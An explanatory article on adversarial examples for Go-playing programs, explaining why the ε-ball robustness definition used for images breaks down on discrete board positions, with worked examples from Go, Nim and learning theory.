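# Small perturbations in discrete input spaces: adversarial attacks on Go positions

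## Go, the networks that play it, and the ε-ball used for images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model errs on it, although the change should not have misled the model. In the textbook case, an attacker shifts the colour of every pixel in a photograph by an amount too small to see, and a classifier that had labelled the picture "cat" now labels it "dog". Much of the theory grew out of this case, as did the usual way of measuring a model's robustness. Both assume that the size of a change can be measured and that a small enough change does not alter the correct answer.

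Each point on a Go board holds a black stone, a white stone or nothing, so it can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can, and the ε-ball used for images does not fit. Yet the best Go programs rely on neural networks much as image classifiers do, and researchers have found both altered positions and ways of playing that make these programs blunder. The meaning of "a small change" for such a program depends on the rules of Go, how the program picks its moves, and what the definition for images requires.

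### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing one stone of their own colour on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 points. Black starts. Two points are neighbours if a line joins them directly; diagonals do not count. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. Stones never move, but a player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the chain and removes it from the board. The opponent's stones come off first, so a player may move into a point surrounded by opposing stones if the move captures some of them. Most rule sets forbid the move otherwise, because the new stone would have no liberties.

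Much of Go's strategy follows from this rule. Suppose a black group encloses a single empty point, called an eye. White can fill all the outside liberties and then play in the eye, which is legal because it captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, White would have to fill both at once, because a stone in only one captures nothing. Such a group is alive, meaning White cannot capture it as long as Black leaves both eyes open. A group that cannot make two eyes against good play is usually dead, even while its stones remain on the board. The exception is seki, a standoff in which whichever side attacks first loses its own stones. For many groups, whether they live or die depends on who moves next.

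A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point of territory, meaning points that only their stones enclose. White also receives komi, a bonus for moving second, typically 7.5 points. If Black ends with 184 points and White with 177, komi brings White to 184.5 and White wins by half a point.

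Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp–Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, skip this step and score the board as it stands, so a dead stone counts for its owner unless the opponent captures it. A program that passes too early under these rules can lose a game that a human referee would award to it.

Go also has rules against endless repetition. When Black captures a single stone, White can sometimes restore the earlier board by capturing the stone Black just played. The ko rule forbids White from doing this immediately. The stricter superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones from the same game. Because these rules depend on earlier moves, two boards that look identical can have different legal moves. Below, "position" means the arrangement of stones on the board, and "state"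 means the position together with whose turn it is, the bans on repetition, the komi and any move history that the program receives as input.

### How the programs choose a move

Nearly every strong Go program of recent years follows the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network f takes a state s and returns (p, v) = f(s). The policy p gives every move a probability, which is a rough estimate, made before any search, of how promising the move is. The value v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win (some programs rescale this to a winning chance between 0 and 1). The network learns from self-play, in which the program plays games against itself. Training pulls v towards the actual result and p towards the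 moves that the program favoured after searching ahead. The training data therefore consist mostly of positions that arise when the program plays a copy of itself.

The thinking is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, or playout, starts at the current state and walks down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in it; the network evaluates that position, and the result feeds into the averages of all the moves that led there. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule by which the program KataGo picks the next move c on each walk. It takes the move with the highest

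V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c)),

where V(c) is the average value found so far below c, P(c) is the network's policy for c, n(c) is the number of playouts that have already gone through c, and N is the total over all the moves available at that point. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected. At the end the program plays the move with the most playouts, or draws one at random with the well-explored moves favoured.

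A toy calculation shows how much the search depends on the policy. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B only 0.001, and playouts through A keep averaging 0.5. For a move it has never tried, KataGo starts from the average value at the parent position and subtracts a penalty, 0.19 here. After 49 playouts through A, A scores 0.5 + 0.14 = 0.64, while B scores 0.31 + 0.01 = 0.32. If nothing else changes, the search first tries B after about 30,000 playouts. Until then, it cannot find out whether B is the winning move. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that an unlimited search would always find the best move by exhausting the possibilities, but that a wrong policy at the root makes a limited search far less efficient.

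The number of search steps a program spends on a move is its number of visits. (Some papers count playouts or simulations, which are nearly the same thing.) With one visit, the program uses the network alone, without search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the KataGo network it attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. A claim that an attack beats KataGo therefore means little without the visit count.

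KataGo is the usual victim, the program under attack. Its code and trained networks are public, so an attacker can run a private copy and query it on any state. It also handles many board sizes and rule sets with a single network. Wang and colleagues chose it because it was the strongest program publicly available and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a weakness in it would suggest weaknesses elsewhere. The networks that Wu described were convolutional, built from small filters that slide across the board as in image recognition. According to the project's log, KataGo switched to transformers, the architecture behind language models, in August 2026. A success rate measured against a 2022 network may not carry over to a later one, so an attack has to be tested again on each network.

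### Adversarial examples and the ε-ball

For images the definition is short. Let x be an image that the classifier f labels correctly. A second image x′ is an adversarial example for x if

f(x′) is wrong, and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the distance between the two images, and ε is the upper limit on that distance. The ε-ball around x is the set of all images within distance ε of x.

The changes an attacker may make need some limit, because without one the attacker could simply swap the picture for a different picture, as Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*. They call the rule for which changes are allowed a threat model. Most authors use the term more broadly, to cover what the attacker may change, knows and wants. The perturbation set of an input x contains all the changed versions of x that the threat model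 allows. The ε-ball is one kind of perturbation set, but adversarial examples can be defined with other kinds.

The distance between two images can be measured in several ways. Suppose an image of three grey pixels has brightness (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and changes to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The differences are 0.03, 0 and −0.04.

- The l-infinity norm (ℓ∞) is the largest single change: 0.04.
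- The l2 norm (ℓ2) is ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The l0 "norm" (ℓ0), which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that changed at all: 2. For inputs made of symbols, the same count is the Hamming distance.

The three distances can rank two changes differently. Compared with the change above, raising all three pixels by 0.03 gives a smaller ℓ∞ distance (0.03 against 0.04), a slightly larger ℓ2 distance (0.052) and a larger ℓ0 distance (3).

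Work on images mostly uses ℓ∞. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary limit is 8/255. Colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Jordan and colleagues give 0.3 as typical, nearly ten times as much.

An attacker who knows the network's weights can find adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that increases the error for each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in that direction. If the step takes the image outside the ε-ball, the attacker moves it back to the nearest point inside. The attacker then repeats the process from the new image. With the usual limit of 8/255,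 *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses steps of 2/255, so four steps in the same direction take a pixel from the centre of the ball to its edge.

The modern literature starts with Szegedy and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes could make accurate image networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that a single gradient step was often enough. In 2017, Madry and colleagues used the repeated version of this attack, PGD, as a defence. Their adversarial training chooses the network's weights to minimise the worst error within the ε-ball around each training image, averaged over all the images. In practice, PGD approximates that worst error. Jordan and colleagues trace the earliest adversarial examples further back, to 2004, when researchers tried to get past spam filters with specially crafted e-mails, which, like Go positions,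 consist of symbols.

Adversarial training is still a standard baseline. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, includes Madry and colleagues' version among the methods to beat. However, adversarial training has not solved the problem. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, using AutoAttack, a fixed battery of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the robust models kept between 27% and 64% accuracy under attack, against 82% to 94% on untouched images. Where architectures could be matched directly, the robust models were also 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones on untouched images. Accuracy under attack falls sharply at larger limits. For one small architecture with PGD training, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*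 (2025) reports 47% at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255.

### Five assumptions behind the ε-ball

These figures are meaningful only because the ε-ball serves several purposes at once. For images it serves them well enough that papers seldom list them, but on a Go board each purpose needs a separate check.

1. **It contains many inputs besides the original.** A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. At 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, which gives something like 10³⁷⁸⁰ images in the ball (a little fewer in practice, since values near 0 or 255 have less room). An attacker has plenty to choose from, and a defender has plenty to protect.

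2. **It leaves the right answer unchanged.** The definition requires f(x′) to be wrong, but hardly anyone asks a person to label x′ afresh. Researchers carry the label of x over to the whole ball. Jordan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the classifier's output on x′ differs from its output on x, and that is evidence of a mistake only if the true label has stayed put.

3. **Its members go unnoticed.** The ℓ∞ limit serves as a stand-in for human perception, and it works in one direction only. A small enough ℓ∞ change is invisible, but Jordan and colleagues note that shifting or rotating a picture slightly is also nearly invisible and produces a large distance. The ball leaves out many harmless changes.

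4. **It allows search by gradient.** Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the error has a slope and an attacker can follow it. Without a slope to follow, finding one bad input among 10³⁷⁸⁰ would be hopeless.

5. **It gives one number by which to compare attacks and defences.** Two laboratories that both report accuracy at 8/255 have faced their models with the same set of permitted changes. Even for images this holds only within one kind of change: Jordan and colleagues found that networks trained to withstand added noise remained vulnerable to small spatial distortions, and the reverse.

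## Why a limit on the size of the change fails on a Go board

The first assumption, that the ball contains many inputs besides the original, fails for Go. The natural distance between two positions is the Hamming distance, which is the number of points where they differ, so two different positions are at least 1 apart. An attacker with a limit of ε = 0.9 can therefore reach only the original position.

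### From one board to hundreds

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, call a classifier certifiably robust at an input, for a given ε, if it gives the same answer everywhere in the ε-ball around that input. They point out that when inputs vary continuously, no classifier can achieve this everywhere unless it gives the same answer to everything, because some inputs always lie within ε of the border between two answers. In Go, with ε below 1, the ball around a position contains no other position, so every program is certifiably robust everywhere, even one with random, untrained weights. Accuracy under attack then equals ordinary accuracy.

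At ε = 1 the attacker suddenly has a great deal of choice. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, and can change to either of the other two, which gives 361 × 2 = 722 changed boards. In general, the number of boards that differ from the original at exactly k points is C(361,k) · 2ᵏ, where C(361,k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of 361:

- k = 1: 722
- k = 2: 259,920
- k = 3: 62,207,520

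Some of these boards are illegal, and how many depends on the position. For example, a white stone inside a one-point black eye has no liberties, so no legal position contains it.

No useful program can be certifiably robust everywhere at ε = 1. Suppose a program predicts a win for Black on one board and a win for White on another. We can get from the first board to the second by removing the first board's stones one at a time, then placing the second board's stones one at a time. Every board along the way is legal, because it is one of the two original boards with stones removed, and removing a stone never reduces another stone's liberties. The prediction must therefore switch between two boards that differ by one stone. Only a program that predicts the same winner on every board avoids this. So every program passes the robustness test at ε = 0.99, no useful program passes it everywhere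 at ε = 1, and no value of ε gives a test of intermediate strictness.

Switching to the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm does not help. A board is commonly fed to a network as grids of 0s and 1s, with one grid marking the stones of the player to move and another marking the opponent's. Adding a stone turns a 0 into a 1. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single entry, so it is exactly 1 between any two different positions, whether they differ by one stone or three hundred. An ℓ∞ ball therefore contains either the original position alone or all 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) arrangements of the board. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the number of changed entries, so limiting it is equivalent to limiting that number, which is the ℓ0 distance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) suggests that ℓ0 may be the better choice for inputs with two-valued features. For a Go board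 it is at least usable, since it distinguishes a change of one stone from a change of ten.

### Digital images are discrete too

One might object that the same argument applies to photographs. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that common formats such as PNG and JPEG store only whole-number colour values. If ε is below 1/255, the ball around such an image also contains only the original.

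Researchers have mostly ignored the fact that pixel values are whole numbers, which makes little difference when the limit on the change is large enough. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats brightness as continuous, solves the attacker's problem, and then rounds each value to the nearest whole number. With a limit of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, rounding rarely changes whether a simple gradient attack succeeds. The paper's own attacks make much smaller changes, so rounding weakens them slightly, but a search that adjusts one pixel value at a time can restore their strength. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) finds a more serious problem. Almost all of the 35 attack methods it analyses produce images with fractional values, and some of these images no longer fool the classifier once they are converted to valid image files.

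These difficulties arise when the limit is close to the smallest possible step. The usual limit for images, 8/255, is eight times that step, so the ball around a CIFAR-10 image holds about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Even at 1/255, where each value can change by at most one, the ball holds about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, and all of them look alike. One step in an image is only 0.4% of the range from black to white, while one step on a Go board is the whole range.

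Pure black-and-white images, which software for reading cheques or licence plates often uses, lie between the two cases. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on them in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*. The attacker faces much the same problem as in Go, because a pixel can't change slightly and the attacker must choose up to k pixels to flip. An image the size of an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so there are about 80 million ways to flip exactly three, compared with about 62 million ways to change three points on a Go board.

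Even so, flipping a single pixel was often enough to make Tesseract, a widely used open-source text reader, mistake one English word for another. These are adversarial examples in the full sense, because a person still reads the original word and sees at most a stray speck. Changing fewer pixels does not always make an attack harder to see, though. When Balkanski and colleagues also restricted their attack to pixels on the border between black and white areas, it needed more flips, but the result was much harder to notice.

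Limiting the size of a change can still be useful when inputs are discrete. A limit of a few pixel flips works tolerably well for a scanned word, because each pixel carries little meaning by itself. In Go, however, a single added stone can give a group its second eye, which can change the correct move and the winner.

### Half a stone

The network can process changes smaller than a whole stone. It multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, so one can enter 0.5 in the grid of black stones and still get a policy and a value. But this input does not correspond to any Go position. The rules do not define the liberties of half a stone or who wins from there, so no output can be right or wrong. The input therefore cannot be an adversarial example, which requires a wrong output. An opponent at the board also could not produce it.

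Attacks on text run into the same problem. A language network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker can follow the gradient to a slightly different list. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, note that the new list may match no word, and that some researchers then substitute the word with the closest embedding. In Go the closest position is usually the original one, since anything less than half a stone rounds to no stone. Balkanski and colleagues describe the same problem for black-and-white images, where rounding undoes small steps, and steps too large for rounding to undo flip many pixels at once because a gradient attack changes every pixel.

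Inputs of this kind may still be useful in training. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several existing defences for language models, including training against disturbances inside the network that need not correspond to any text. Similar training might make a Go network less erratic, but this would have to be tested on real boards.

### Why gradients do not give a legal edit

The fourth assumption was that an attacker can search the ball by following the gradient. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, and adding a stone is not a small change. As an invented example of how a network could behave, suppose that a fraction a of a black stone on point A raises the network's error by 0.4a − 0.9a², and that a fraction b of one on point B raises it by −0.1b + 0.8b². An attacker following the gradient from the empty points would choose A, but a whole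 stone there lowers the error by 0.5, while a whole stone on B raises it by 0.7.

| | Slope at zero | Effect of 3% of a stone | Effect of a whole stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | +0.4 | +0.011 | −0.5 |
| Point B | −0.1 | −0.002 | +0.7 |

According to the gradient, changing A would help the attack and changing B would not. This is correct for 3% of a stone, which is about the size of the change allowed to a pixel at 8/255. However, a whole stone on A makes the victim play better, and the attack would have succeeded with a whole stone on B.

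A gradient step can also produce a position that breaks the rules of Go. It may raise the entries for both a black and a white stone on the same point, or fill a chain's last liberty without removing the chain. If the program's input includes recent moves, the new stones must also be consistent with those moves.

Tree search adds a further obstacle. A tiny change in the network's outputs usually leaves the search's choice of branch unchanged, but occasionally it sends the search down a different one. The program's final move therefore stays constant over small changes and then jumps, so there is no gradient to follow even where the network has one.

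Gradients can still help an attacker choose which changes to try. Belinkov and Glass describe attacks on text that use gradients to rank the words most worth changing, then replace them with other words. An attacker can also measure the effect of each change directly, without gradients. Balkanski and colleagues do this by flipping a pixel and recording how far the classifier's confidence drops.

Trying every change to a single point on a Go board takes at most 722 runs of the victim, or about 36,000 network evaluations if the victim uses 50 visits per move. The same exhaustive search takes about 13 million evaluations for two points and 3.1 billion for three. Losing the gradient therefore hardly matters when changing one point, but an attacker who changes more needs some way to narrow down the candidates. Lan and colleagues developed one that uses no gradients.

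### Komi, the turn and the ko ban

One part of a Go state, the komi, can vary continuously, since scoring works with a komi of 7.4 as well as 7.5. The score on the board is always a whole number, so with either komi Black wins exactly when Black leads by at least 8 points on the board. The same is true for any komi strictly between 7 and 8. If only winning counts, a ball with a radius just under 0.5 around a komi of 7.5 therefore contains infinitely many inputs with the same right answer.

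A program that blundered when komi moved from 7.5 to 7.4 would be making a real mistake, but players use only whole and half points, so its training may never have included such a value. A similarly small change, from 6.9 to 7.1, reverses the result of every game that Black leads by exactly 7 points before komi, such as the game scored 184 to 177 above. Changing komi also leaves all 361 points of the board unchanged, so robustness to it is very weak evidence of robustness to changes in the stones.

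If distance counts only stones, even a ball of radius 0 can contain Go states with different right answers, because a state also includes whose turn it is and any ko ban. Suppose an unsettled group lives if Black moves first and dies if White does. The state with Black to move and the state with White to move have the same stones, so their Hamming distance is 0. The distance is also 0 between two states that differ only in a ko ban, even if the banned capture is the move that wins the game.

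There are two ways to repair this. One is to hold everything except the stones fixed. Lan and colleagues do part of this by requiring that the change leave the same player to move. The other is to treat the turn and each ban as extra symbols, so that changing one of them also counts as 1. Two different states are then always at least 1 apart, but the value given to these changes is arbitrary. When handing over the turn decides whether a large group lives, there is no good reason to count it the same as adding one stone in a corner.

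### Distance in points and distance in moves

Since a game of Go advances by moves, one could instead measure distance by the number of moves from one state to another, but the two measures often give different results.

| Change | Points that differ | Moves to get there | Moves to get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| White captures a chain of 29 stones | 30 | 1 | impossible |
| Black adds a stone and White passes | 1 | 2 | impossible |
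| White passes | 0 | 1 | 1, but the second pass ends the game |
| A black stone turns white and nothing else changes | 1 | usually impossible | usually impossible |

Capturing 29 stones changes thirty points on the board, because the capturing stone is added as well. That is far more than any plausible limit on Hamming distance would allow an attacker, yet an opponent can do it in one ordinary move. Changing a single stone from black to white is the smallest possible change by Hamming distance, but hardly any sequence of play produces it.

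Hamming distance is the same from x to y as from y to x, but distance in moves is not symmetric. If a capture turns x into y, then y is one move away from x, but under superko the players can never return to x in that game. Jordan and colleagues set three requirements for a measure of similarity between images, including symmetry and efficient computation. Hamming distance is easy to compute, while finding the shortest line of play between two arbitrary boards may take a large search.

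A limit on the number of moves describes what an opponent can do, unlike a limit on the number of points changed. From any state, one move leads to at most 362 others, by placing a stone on an empty point or passing. But limiting the number of moves does not guarantee a small effect, because a single move may be the capture that decides the game.

### Whether the change has to be small

The third assumption, that changes go unnoticed, fails on a Go board because, as Lan and colleagues observe, any change to the board is visible. How much this matters depends on whether an attacker needs to go unnoticed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that attackers seldom do, even with images.

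Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all of them assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it by at most ε. They then looked for real situations that fit this assumption. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who wants to confuse a self-driving car can knock over the stop sign. None of these attackers needs a change that nobody can detect, and Gilmer and colleagues reported that they could not find a compelling case that required one.

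Even an attacker who wants to stay hidden would gain little from staying within the ε-ball, because it excludes barely visible changes such as shifting the whole image by one pixel. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary images make this attack easier.

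They also tested the best MNIST defence of the time, the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. When the attacker could change background pixels freely but not the digit itself, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. Both changes are obvious but leave the digit readable.

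The test set attack has a counterpart in Go. Lan and colleagues mention "blind spots", positions from famous problems in which a program's policy gives the best move a probability of almost zero. They do not count these as adversarial examples, because most human players also find them hard. Gilmer and colleagues define adversarial examples more broadly, as any inputs designed to cause a mistake, so by their definition deliberately setting up such a position would be an attack.

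The usual reply is that the ε-ball was never meant to represent real attackers. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls it a toy game and compares it to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly used in genetics research. It considers the game good for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical security. The ball is useful mainly for supplying labels, since every image in a small enough ball can be given the original's label. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, defended small changes as a subject of basic research in a note to their paper. Carlini and colleagues call the model "highly limited", but they argue that a classifier that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. More recently, Rando and colleagues have described robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient, useful because it lets researchers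 compare methods, and still largely unsolved.

For images, this reply justifies the ball as a test that a robust classifier has to pass. It gives less support to the hope that solving the toy problem would also solve others, and Gilmer and colleagues found that the best solutions at the time had not worked for other kinds of change.

Even the modest claim that a robust player must pass the test fails on a Go board. The claim requires a ball that contains changed inputs, all with the same right answer as the original. Below ε = 1 the ball contains no changed positions, so passing the test is meaningless. At ε = 1 the ball around some positions includes boards on which one stone has changed the winner. A perfect player would change its answer on those boards and therefore fail the test.

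## When one stone changes the right answer

The second assumption was that a small enough change doesn't affect the right answer. Two situations that beginners learn early show how a single stone can change it in Go.

### A ladder and an eye

A chain with only one liberty is in atari, and the opponent can capture it on the next move. A ladder is a series of ataris that drives a chain diagonally across the board. Suppose White has a stone at C3 (letters count columns from the left and skip I, numbers count rows from the bottom). Black has stones at B3, C2 and D2, and the diagonal from there to the top right corner is empty. Black plays C4, leaving the white stone one liberty, at D3. If White extends to D3, the chain has two liberties, E3 and D4. Black takes E3, White has to extend to D4, Black takes D5, and so on. White's last extension, to T18, reaches the edge of the board and leaves the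 chain only one liberty, so Black captures 32 stones with the 63rd move of the sequence.

If White also has a stone at Q16, thirteen lines from C3 in both directions, then extending to Q15 at move 50 connects White's chain to that stone and gives the chain three liberties. Black can no longer give atari, and White can attack the thin line of black stones along the path. The stone at Q16 therefore changes C4 from a good move to a disastrous one.

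Strong players would not play either sequence out. White would give up C3 if the extra stone were absent, and Black would not start the ladder if it were present. The stone at Q16 is therefore worth much less than 32 captured stones, but the fate of one corner can still decide a close game. To help KataGo's network, a separate routine works out ladders and passes it the results. Adding the stone at Q16 therefore also changes the network's input at C3, so two positions at distance 1 on the board can be further apart in the input.

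The other example is a black group that encloses three empty points in a row. White's living stones surround it and fill all its outside liberties. Black can make two eyes and live by playing the middle point, but not if White plays there first. The table shows the effect of editing one of the three points before play continues.

| Change inside the eye | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
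| None | lives | dies |
| Black stone in the middle | lives | lives |
| White stone in the middle | dies | dies |
| Black stone at one end | dies | dies |
| White stone at one end | lives | dies |

An extra stone can hurt its owner. With Black to move the group lives, but a black stone already at one end leaves two adjacent points, which make only one eye. If the group is a ring of 12 stones around a three-point eye, all 15 points go to Black if it lives and to White if it dies, so the score margin changes by 30.

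A handicap match in July 2026 gives some idea of what stones are worth at the start of a game. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1, starting each game with two extra stones on the board. The Korea Times put this head start at 18.5 points and an estimated 99% chance of winning, and Korea JoongAng Daily at roughly 18 points. White usually gives up most of the komi in a handicap game, so the stones may not explain the whole advantage. Even so, a Hamming distance of 2 from the empty board is enough to make a game between equals very one-sided.

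### Nim, where the answer is exact

In Go one can rarely prove how a change affects the result. In Nim one always can. The game starts with several heaps of counters. Each player in turn removes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column:

| | Heaps 3, 4, 7 | Heaps 3, 4, 6 |
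|---|---|---|
| First heap | 011 | 011 |
| Second heap | 100 | 100 |
| Third heap | 111 | 110 |
| XOR | 000 | 001 |

The bottom row, called the XOR or nim-sum, has a 0 under each column with an even number of 1s and a 1 under each column with an odd number. If the row is all zeros, the player to move loses against correct play. Their move changes exactly one heap, so it makes at least one column odd, and the opponent can always make every column even again. When no counters remain, every column is even, so the opponent takes the last counter.

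The player to move therefore loses with heaps of 3, 4 and 7 but wins with heaps of 3, 4 and 6, where the only winning move is to take one counter from the heap of three. Adding or removing one counter in any heap of a lost position makes it a win for the player to move.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, tested whether an AlphaZero-style program can learn this rule from self-play. Their network received each heap as a row of 1s and 0s, so removing one counter flipped one symbol. After 500 rounds of training with five heaps, which allow 3,840 states, its value estimate was correct about the winner about 90% of the time. With six heaps the figure was just over 60%, and with seven it stayed near 50%, no better than chance.

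Small changes misled the program even with five heaps. At the starting position of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the policy gave 97.9% to the winning move, which removes the whole heap of nine. When the heap of seven was cut to five, the winning move was to take seven from the heap of nine, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight. More than four million simulations did not correct the mistake, and only about nine of them (0.00021%) went to the winning move.

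Zhou and Riis blame the difficulty of learning parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. To test this, they changed the game so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. Parity no longer mattered, and the same program learned the best strategy within ten rounds. They also tested five-heap Nim with the network replaced by a table that stored each state separately. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network, but it was no better at predicting the winner. This supports their explanation of the network's move choices more than of its value estimates. They say they did not try to prove that such programs can never master Nim.

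They distinguish two levels of skill. A champion wins from the normal starting position, often by steering the game towards familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. Self-play mainly rewards becoming a champion, whereas an attacker who edits the board tests whether the program is an expert.

### Counting the changes that matter

A function's sensitivity measures how much single changes to its input affect its output. Let f take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) defines the sensitivity of f at an input x as the number of positions i where flipping the i-th bit changes f(x). The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ inputs.

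The majority function on three bits returns whichever value occurs more often. Its sensitivity at 000 is 0, because no single flip changes the majority. At 001 it is 2, because flipping either 0 gives the 1s a majority. The average over all eight inputs is 1.5. The sensitivity of parity on three bits is always 3, because every flip changes the answer. For n bits it is always n, the highest sensitivity any function can have. Functions that use only a few of their inputs have low sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) discusses functions that depend on at most k bits, whose sensitivity is never more than k.

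The same count works for the eye above, where six single-point changes are possible. Three of them kill the group if Black moves next, and one saves it if White moves next. Go is probably closer to majority than to parity, because one stone seldom matters when a player is far ahead and often matters when the game is close. Zhou and Riis also point out that if part of a Go board is hidden, the rest usually still gives some indication of who is winning, whereas in Nim, hiding even a small part can remove all of that information.

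Parity is thus a worst case, and the results for Nim do not carry over directly to Go. But the second assumption fails for Go if even one position has nonzero sensitivity.

### Two definitions of a robust error

If the right answer can change inside the ball, it matters which answer the program's output is compared with. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, set out two possibilities. Let c(x) be the right answer for an input x, and h(x) the program's answer. Draw x at random, and let the attacker replace it with any z in B(x), the set of inputs within Hamming distance ρ of x. The program's robust error is then one of these probabilities:

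- **Constant in the ball:** the probability that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x).
- **Exact in the ball:** the probability that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z).

The constant version compares the program's output with the right answer for the original input, while the exact version compares it with the right answer for the changed input. The two versions can give very different results in Nim. Suppose the original state has heaps of 3, 4 and 7, and the attacker may remove at most one counter from the heap of 7.

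| Program | Answer for 3, 4, 7 | Answer for 3, 4, 6 | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the XOR rule | loss | win | error | no error |
| Always answers "loss" | loss | loss | no error | error |

Under the constant definition, the perfect Nim program fails and the useless one passes. Gourdeau and colleagues show that a perfect program also fails for any parity function that uses at least one bit. Its constant-in-the-ball error is 100% as soon as the attacker may flip one bit, while its exact-in-the-ball error is always zero. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the ball grows to contain every input, the best program under the constant definition gives the same answer everywhere, while the best program under the exact definition is always right.

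Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the constant version "corrupted instance" and the exact version "error region". They add "prediction change", the test that Jordan and colleagues used, which requires only h(z) ≠ h(x). The constant and exact versions coincide if c(z) = c(x) for every z in the ball, a condition they call truth proximity, which is the same as the second assumption. For prediction change to agree with both, the program must also be right about the original input.

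Both papers favor the exact version, which is also necessary for Go. When the output is a move, the definition needs a small adjustment because several moves may be equally good. An error is then any move outside the set of best moves for the changed state. The winner and the best move must be checked separately, because an added stone can change the best move without changing who wins.

### An attacker who flips one bit

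The exact definition no longer punishes a program for being right, but it doesn't make robustness easy to learn. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that an attacker who can flip a single bit is enough to defeat learning in general, under these conditions:

- The inputs are strings of n bits, and errors count as exact in the ball with ρ = 1.
- The learner receives random examples with their right answers. It may not ask about inputs of its own choosing.
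- The number of examples may grow only polynomially with n and with the accuracy and confidence required. Computing time is unlimited.
- The learner has to succeed whatever distribution the examples come from, and whichever function in a known class produced the answers.

A learner can then succeed only if the class is trivial, meaning that for each n it contains at most two functions, and these differ on every input. In that case a single example identifies the right function.

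In their simplest illustration, the function c₁ returns the first bit of the input and c₂ returns the second. Suppose the two bits are equal in every unperturbed input. The examples then look the same whether the true function is c₁ or c₂, and a learner that picks either makes no errors on these inputs. But an attacker can flip the first bit of 00 to get 10, where c₁ gives 1 and c₂ gives 0. Whatever a program outputs for 10, it is wrong under one of the two functions. If a fair coin decides which function is true, the expected robust error is at least one half, however many examples the learner has seen.

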